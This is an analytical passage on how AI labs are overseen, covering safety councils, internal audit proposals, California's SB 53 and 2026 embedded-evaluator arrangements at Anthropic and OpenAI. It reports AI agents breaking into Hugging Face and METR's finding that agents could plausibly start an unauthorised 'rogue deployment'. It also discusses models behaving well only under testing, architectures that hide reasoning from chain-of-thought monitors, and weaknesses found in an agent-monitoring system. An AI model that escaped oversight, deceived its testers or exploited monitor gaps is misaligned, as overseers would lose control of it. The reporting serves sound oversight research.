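At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the company's plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning level for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as possible reviewers. Schuett thought in 2024 that the Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding Google's ethical principles for AI.

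Meta's 2025 framework leaves the final judgement on a model's risk to senior decision-makers. It says Meta will stop developing a model if the risk is critical and the company can't reduce it. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", each responsible for one type of danger, such as cyberattacks. None of the three companies' frameworks describes an official whom executives can't overrule or remove.

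In the table below, "not stated" means the company's main safety policy did not cover the point in 2025. The fifth column describes what a person in the role would probably miss unless someone volunteered it.

| Role | Who appoints | Who removes | Sees by right | Sees only if told | Can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Reports and information it demands from leaders | Projects it doesn't know to ask about | A release, until concerns are resolved |
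| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Company leaders, when one-year terms end | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anything the reports omit | Nothing; it advises |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Not stated | Assessments under the policy; staff reports of violations | Work that nobody submits for assessment | Training or deployment that needs the officer's approval |
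| Anthropic board | Shareholders and the trust | Whoever elected the director | Books and records, on request | Problems known only to staff | Any company decision, by vote |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Existing trustees, when one-year terms end | Notice of certain major corporate actions | Details of models and research | Nothing directly; it can replace directors |
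| Google DeepMind councils | Not stated | Not stated | Response plans for models at a warning level | Models that nobody has tested | A response plan, by refusing approval |
| Meta senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | Risk assessments | Anything the assessments omit | Development or release |
| xAI risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What OpenAI's board didn't hear

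Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In a podcast in May 2024, she said the board had not been told in advance and learned about the launch on Twitter. She gave this as an example of how Sam Altman, the chief executive, had kept information from the board, which dismissed him in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He said an outside law firm had found that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. His reply concerned the reasons for the dismissal, so it did not contradict Toner's account of the launch. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events.

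OpenAI's managers may have left the board uninformed simply because they didn't think a new chat window needed the directors' attention. The company called ChatGPT a research preview, and customers had already been using closely related models for months. An overseer who hears only what managers consider important depends on their judgement, even when they are honest.

The second episode concerns a safety board that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft ran jointly. Major releases needed its approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised secret development, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some Bing users had received answers from an early version of the model and that the board had not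 reviewed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned of this by chance, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal (2025). After a six-hour board meeting, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway and asked about the missing approval. Neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it at the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

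The India test is the better established of these two stories because Microsoft confirmed it. Both show why an approval rule needs a record that an overseer can check without asking the executives who were supposed to follow the rule. Toner could check the three additions only because she knew about them. A server that loads only models with a registered approval would have blocked the India test, or at least forced someone to override the block and leave a trace.

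### Turnover in OpenAI's safety posts

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. The team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change.

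An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela was excited about his new area and would probably stay involved in preparedness. OpenAI had spread the preparedness team's work across several groups and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, led the group. Its leaders would serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. The spokesperson said that the company's safety practices remained "really rigorous".

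Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, also left that summer. Achiam had earlier led a team on the company's mission. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, after less than a year. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but the company said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

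People change jobs often in this industry, and OpenAI lost senior sales and operations staff in the same weeks, so the departures don't prove that anyone pushed out its critics. They are still a serious problem for oversight, because a newcomer needs months to learn which projects exist and whom to ask about them, and a one-year term leaves little time to use that knowledge. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was impossible to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. If safety staff couldn't find this out, a part-time director would have been even less likely to.

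In autumn 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say that their sudden dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had worked closely with outside safety organisations, which they say was normal practice at the company until then.

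OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to the researchers' safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's central principle, that people must remain able to monitor the most advanced models, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. The public evidence doesn't establish why the researchers were dismissed. But if staff have become more cautious, the directors have lost a valuable source of information, since they heard about the India test from an employee.

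### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that labs should set up an internal audit function like those that banks and most other listed companies already have. His paper is a revised version of *AGI labs need an internal audit function*. He reasons that directors are responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

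Many companies divide risk management into three "lines". At an AI lab, the first would be the teams that build and deploy models, which are responsible for managing the risks of their own work. The second would be risk specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third would be internal auditors, who take no part in the company's main work and report to the board. A chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, and the chief auditor advises the board on how reliable that report is.

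Schuett then explains why a lab's safety tests need this kind of check:

- The lab may not test for some dangerous abilities at all. Auditors can examine how it chose its tests and compare them with other developers' tests.
- A result in the laboratory may say little about behaviour in ordinary use. Auditors can use early results to predict later ones and see how well the predictions hold.
- The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Auditors can sit in on their discussions and challenge a convenient reading of the results.
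- A model might behave well only because it is being tested. Auditors with enough technical skill can look for signs of deception themselves.

Auditors could also check whether a lab keeps its promises to pause. Pausing is expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett would have auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following its policy or merely ticking boxes. An auditor who reports to the board would be harder to exclude from meetings than Google's privacy reviewers were during Dragonfly.

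Staff could also report misconduct to the auditors, who work inside the company but are independent of management. An engineer could therefore report a dangerous model without revealing its details to outsiders.

Schuett acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposal. Audits annoy people and cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found faults that took weeks or months more to fix. Executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He also says it is hard to know whether internal auditors would have changed anything in OpenAI's dispute with Altman.

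Evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. The studies Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but this could partly be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit team, so the idea was untested at AI labs. He concludes that adoption should not be left to the labs and that regulation may eventually have to require it.

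### How much an auditor would need to see

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) ask whether a lab could safely allow this, given that a leak of its model weights might be catastrophic. They divide the information into four kinds.

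| Information | Examples | What auditors can't establish without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Instructions, system documents, test methods | Whether a safeguard is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, staff messages | Whether people follow the procedure |
| Technical | Weights, logs, test results | Whether the model and its safeguards work as claimed |

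Items further down the table are generally more dangerous if leaked and more valuable as evidence. An auditor restricted to the first two rows could certify a well-written procedure that everyone ignores. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. The company had a risk register and a policy for handling incidents, but had not fixed a known weakness in its software.

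They recommend limiting access rather than refusing it altogether. Auditors could work in a sealed computer environment, see the most sensitive material for a fixed time, or make a limited number of requests while the lab records what they do. If the lab still refuses, the auditors should state in their report that they can give only limited assurance. This would be useful to a board, because directors who read that auditors could not enter a project would learn that it exists and that someone is guarding it closely.

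They favour a mixed staffing arrangement, in which a chief auditor employed by the lab would lead the work and bring in outside specialists, who might see only part of the evidence. In some cases, only the chief auditor could see the most sensitive material. This would make the chief auditor very similar to a cross-compartment overseer, with the same drawback that a great deal depends on one person.

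The usual yearly audit would be too slow for the parts of a lab that change fastest. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly checks of how decisions are made, more frequent checks of the riskiest work, and automated monitoring of security systems. A lab could also order a special review after an incident and get results in six to eight weeks. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety staff's time, because auditors need to interview them.

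The EU's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage serious risks effectively, and to report the result to the board or an equivalent body. The developer can choose who does the assessment. Gomez and colleagues wrote partly to help companies meet this commitment, but they don't say who should decide what each auditor can see. If the chief executive decides, they can keep the auditor away from the projects that most need checking.

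### Two designs for new bodies

One published design for governing internal models splits the work between a staff team and an independent board. The team would test a model before anyone used it inside the lab, set limits on its use and write a report. The board would then decide whether the lab could use the model, who could use it and for what. Its members could be outside experts or, as models become a matter of national security, government officials.

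This board would have more day-to-day power than any existing body in the table of lab roles. It could review how staff use a model each day, check their permissions, ask for further tests and order an outside assessment. But a separate document would define which information it may request, and the design gives it no standing right to enter every compartment. The board would learn about a model from the team's report, so it would not learn about a secret model that never reached the team.

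*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that, for a single national project, Congress give a board of civilian technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use in research. Potentially irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

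Whether the board can see every compartment depends on how the project organises its contractors. If each contractor sees only one part of the work, a board with the same access as a contractor could see very little. A better rule would give the board the combined access of all the contractors.

The same plan suggests a special inspector general for the project, who would have the clearest claim to access every compartment. Ordinary inspectors general lack the technical knowledge for the job, so the office would need to hire specialists. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage of a model's development but would not have to decide how to respond.

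The plan also gives junior staff unusual power. Anyone on a technical team could halt a training run that seemed dangerous, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel, perhaps of internal auditors, and stay anonymous by sending a representative. This would help an overseer a great deal, because a halted run draws attention to concerns that staff might otherwise keep private.

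### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

The three parts resemble how listed companies check their accounts. Internal controls are the routine approvals and records that keep staff within the rules. An outside auditor tests whether the controls work, and a committee of directors supervises the process. Adopting all three could be a large improvement for a company that has no board committee on AI safety. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024.

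How well the accord works for secret projects will depend on what the auditor may examine. To avoid the position of Google's privacy auditor during Dragonfly, the auditor would need the lab's computing records as well as its list of projects. The company could also let the board committee choose and pay the auditor, so that the executives being audited couldn't replace one who asked awkward questions.

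### Staff reports under California law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers at AI developers. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid these employees to report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, and may not punish them for doing so.

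The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain uses or failures of AI.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Anyone who makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company has to share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove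 that it would have acted the same way without the report.

This gives directors a regular source of information that doesn't depend on chance conversations. It works less well when work is divided into compartments. In the invented example of the four teams, the engineer who writes deferential practice dialogues probably has no formal responsibility for safety incidents, so this part of the Act may not protect that engineer. The engineer would also have little reason to suspect that one harmless-looking task could lead to catastrophe. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected illegal conduct, but each of the four tasks may be legal.

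*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* raises a similar problem with a federal law that protects government contractors. The law also requires a substantial and specific danger, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The paper mentions a broader test that would protect anyone who reasonably believed their report would make a catastrophe less likely.

An oversight officer would almost certainly count as a covered employee under California law. The law would therefore give the officer some protection against being dismissed for telling the attorney general about a dangerous project, but it would not give the officer access to the project.

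### The closest existing role

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to an overseer with access across compartments. The chief executive is no longer a member, and the committee can demand information and delay a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably sees more from day to day, but Jared Kaplan was one of the company's leaders when he took the post, and an overseer has to be able to investigate the leaders too.

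The committee has no way to find out what it hasn't been told. Under OpenAI's published rules, leaders brief the committee and answer its requests, but the rules don't give it a complete list of models or let it send someone into a project unannounced. Its members have other jobs, and no published rule lets them keep an inquiry secret from the executives who must supply the evidence. Outside evaluators such as METR have examined parts of the company's work, but only for limited purposes.

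OpenAI could fix much of this by having its existing committee appoint a full-time chief auditor, as Schuett recommends, and give that person the right to read the whole model registry, enter every compartment and question any employee. The auditor would report to the committee, and only the committee could dismiss them. Company leaders would also no longer decide which projects the committee hears about.

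## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

None of the leading AI labs has announced an overseer with a right to enter every compartment. The closest thing to a trial of this role came in 2026, when several labs let outsiders study unreleased models and internal records. Some of these outsiders were embedded evaluators, assessors from another organisation who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff. Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from METR, which has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI and usually publishes the limits on its access along with its findings.

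### METR's pilot at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited chain of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, without waiting for a product launch. It asked whether the company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't yet make it highly resistant to security measures. METR expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

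METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

The public report opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This helps because readers of a redacted report normally can't tell whether the missing parts matter. But METR alone judged what was important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

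METR also let any company leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had joined, so more than four companies may have started.

METR said that it depends on good relationships with the labs and that this affected its work. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is small. But an overseer that needs the goodwill of the labs it oversees can drift towards capture through many such choices.

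METR has also criticised a lab publicly. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its view, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

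### The negotiations over publication

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. A few days later, the company said these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

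Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

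The labs feared that an evaluator would carry secrets to a rival. Two precautions under discussion were having a lab employee observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder to copy files, but engineers would be less willing to describe a problem in front of a company representative. METR asked to interview staff privately for its own work. A ban on working at two labs at once would limit what one careless or dishonest evaluator could reveal, but it would mean losing the comparisons that only someone who has seen several labs can make.

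Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Companies routinely put such clauses in supplier contracts, but they are a bigger problem for an evaluator, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may also be a trade secret.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord requires independent evaluation but leaves the terms to the companies, so a lab could accept or ignore the letter.

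### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

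This encouragement may matter as much as the laptops. Engineers on Google's Project Dragonfly risked dismissal if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project, whereas Anthropic has asked its engineers to tell METR about worrying experiments.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
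| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's first task in this arrangement was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a new evaluator in the first tier lets Anthropic learn whether the evaluator can keep secrets, and how critical it is, before deciding whether to move it to a higher tier. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of the two had determined the decision.

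Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. A public objection would embarrass Anthropic and warn readers that something important may be missing, but nobody can settle the dispute by ordering Anthropic to publish the redacted material.

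Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

### What METR can't see

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Reuters' accounts differ slightly on model architecture. CNA's later story says it is off limits, without qualification, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only "certain model architecture details" and describes the three categories as grounds for redaction. METR may therefore be able to read more architectural information than the shorter summaries suggest.

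The exclusion of customer data is the easiest to justify, since customers never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But without that data, METR can't check for itself whether a fault it found in testing also occurs in ordinary use, or how often Anthropic's filters miss a dangerous request. It has to accept Anthropic's figures or ask for anonymised examples that Anthropic's staff have selected.

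Privileged material is mostly confidential communication between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. An overseer who can't read it may know what a project does without knowing whether the company's lawyers thought it was legal, or what facts they were given. The NSA's inspector general was in that position when the White House refused to show him the legal opinion behind the surveillance programme he was checking. Companies also often have lawyers run internal investigations after an accident, which may make the clearest account of what happened privileged, even though the underlying facts are not.

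This exclusion also has a good legal reason. US law lets a bank show privileged documents to its supervisors without losing the privilege. A lab that showed its privileged documents to a non-profit would probably lose the privilege, and anyone suing the lab could then ask for the documents. Congress would have to extend the banks' rule to AI evaluators to remove the problem.

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how information moves through it. It helps determine how much the model can work out internally before it writes anything down. Monitoring often relies on the written chain of thought to detect what a model intends, so an architecture that moves more of the reasoning inside the network could make monitoring less useful. An evaluator without access to the design can still test for this indirectly, such as by measuring how well the model solves hard problems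 without writing out its reasoning. But the evaluator might not know about a new design until a model based on it already existed.

Architecture is also unusually easy to leak, because a researcher can remember the main idea of a new design and explain it to a rival in conversation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Anthropic gave this high risk of leaking as its reason for excluding its outside overseer from the subject. Architecture is one of the subjects on which safety researchers most want an independent opinion, and a cross-compartment overseer would, by definition, need access to it.

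### The assessment of 5 November

METR's most detailed study of a lab so far examined the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear faster than a company can prepare for them. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data about training and computing power, and interviews with researchers. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

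Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates they weighed covered a wide range.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 | Effect of AI on the company's research |
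| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Growth in test scores, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth in test scores, with unreleased models included |
| The same calculation with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Most fitted the data about equally well |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them | Test scores, interviews and evidence that Anthropic later redacted |

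METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

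METR also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

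The public version would have left a reader more reassured than Anthropic's own analysts were, although nothing in it was plainly false and 1.97 is below 2. Only someone entitled to see both versions could point this out. This is the best example so far of what deep access can add.

METR studied three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, as well as one from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic uses different codenames internally. Substitute names protect Anthropic's secrets if METR's notes leak, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to match a model in a spreadsheet with the same model in a computing log or a staff message. A full-time overseer would need the real names to do this matching and discover models missing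 from a registry.

According to Brinsa, one of METR's most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. For a model the company never releases, this date serves as a launch date. A registry that records the dates of each use would supply it automatically.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reasons

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR said that for the public version, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." It added that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

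This did not breach the terms of 15 October. The study had begun before them, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, and much of the evidence about what causes a speed-up doesn't obviously fit any of them, except perhaps architecture. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better test of how much Anthropic will let the public read.

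McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The second reason is serious, because if METR had identified a particular research method as the main cause, every competitor would have tried it. But both reasons lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one explains any given redaction. Anthropic also had a particular interest in guarding commercial secrets that month because it was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever.

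By then McCandlish was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the post his fellow co-founder Jared Kaplan took in 2024. So the company's main internal safety official was explaining to the public why it couldn't see the evidence. He may well have been right, but someone independent of the company's leadership would have been more convincing.

METR reported that it saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times during the study. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, thezvi writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have helped people judge what happens next. The commentary also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic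 acceleration" in its safety policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in her own name, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of how humans could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on verdicts alone. Financial auditors can sign off accounts because people agree on how to count money. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

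The November assessment supports her. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Another team of evaluators could provide one by reading the same pages in confidence, even if they stay redacted in public.

For an overseer who reports to a board, public redactions matter less than who receives the full text. Directors and a regulator have the authority to act, and they would have known everything METR knew if they had read all 100 pages. If only Anthropic's executives had read them, the executives would have learned something about their own company, and everyone else would have had to trust them.

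### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI first gave outsiders deep access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when it let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate the agents' behaviour. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, the investigation instead took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

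The gaps may have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic also overlooked a set of its own transcripts that year. But investigators with a two-day limit might have missed them. An overseer with permanent access could have searched OpenAI's records directly for as long as necessary.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report, which appeared on 26 August. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access it eventually gave. They acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting investigators after the next serious incident had shaped some drafting and redaction decisions.

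People at OpenAI had disagreed about how much access to give METR. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had appointed as the investigators' technical contact, said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

In a smaller pilot that followed, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR published the results on 22 October and said OpenAI had redacted some of them. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring.

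### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang a few weeks after the Hugging Face report appeared. The dispute over the reasons also concerns what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story confused. The company began a leak investigation, and its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected source, according to Balesni. Greenblatt had been Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the Hugging Face logs. He denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since made him an employee.

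OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for dismissal | They violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once | The official reason was a pretext; OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside groups |
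| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared any with anyone outside the company |
| Contact with Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | Balesni had permission to talk to him; Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang she was dismissed for repeatedly opening it; she says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it, and had asked to lose the access nearly a year before |
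| Explanation given | An internal investigation established the violations | Nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI said on X that it remained committed to outside evaluators. It also gave NPR, which produced the story, an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations, and the researchers can't prove that they never shared a secret.

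Whoever is right, other employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can become part of a leak investigation. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The two sides might agree on this, because naming an approved channel and the permitted subjects would help both staff and the security team. The lab would have to keep managers from reading the channel, or employees would avoid it for anything sensitive.

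### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. The blogger thezvi collected the announcements and the reactions to them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
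| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

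Depending on the task, the evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and time with the engineers responsible. This is much deeper access than the usual test of a finished product involves. But each evaluator gets it for only one subject, and METR's study covers one training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are unusually detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

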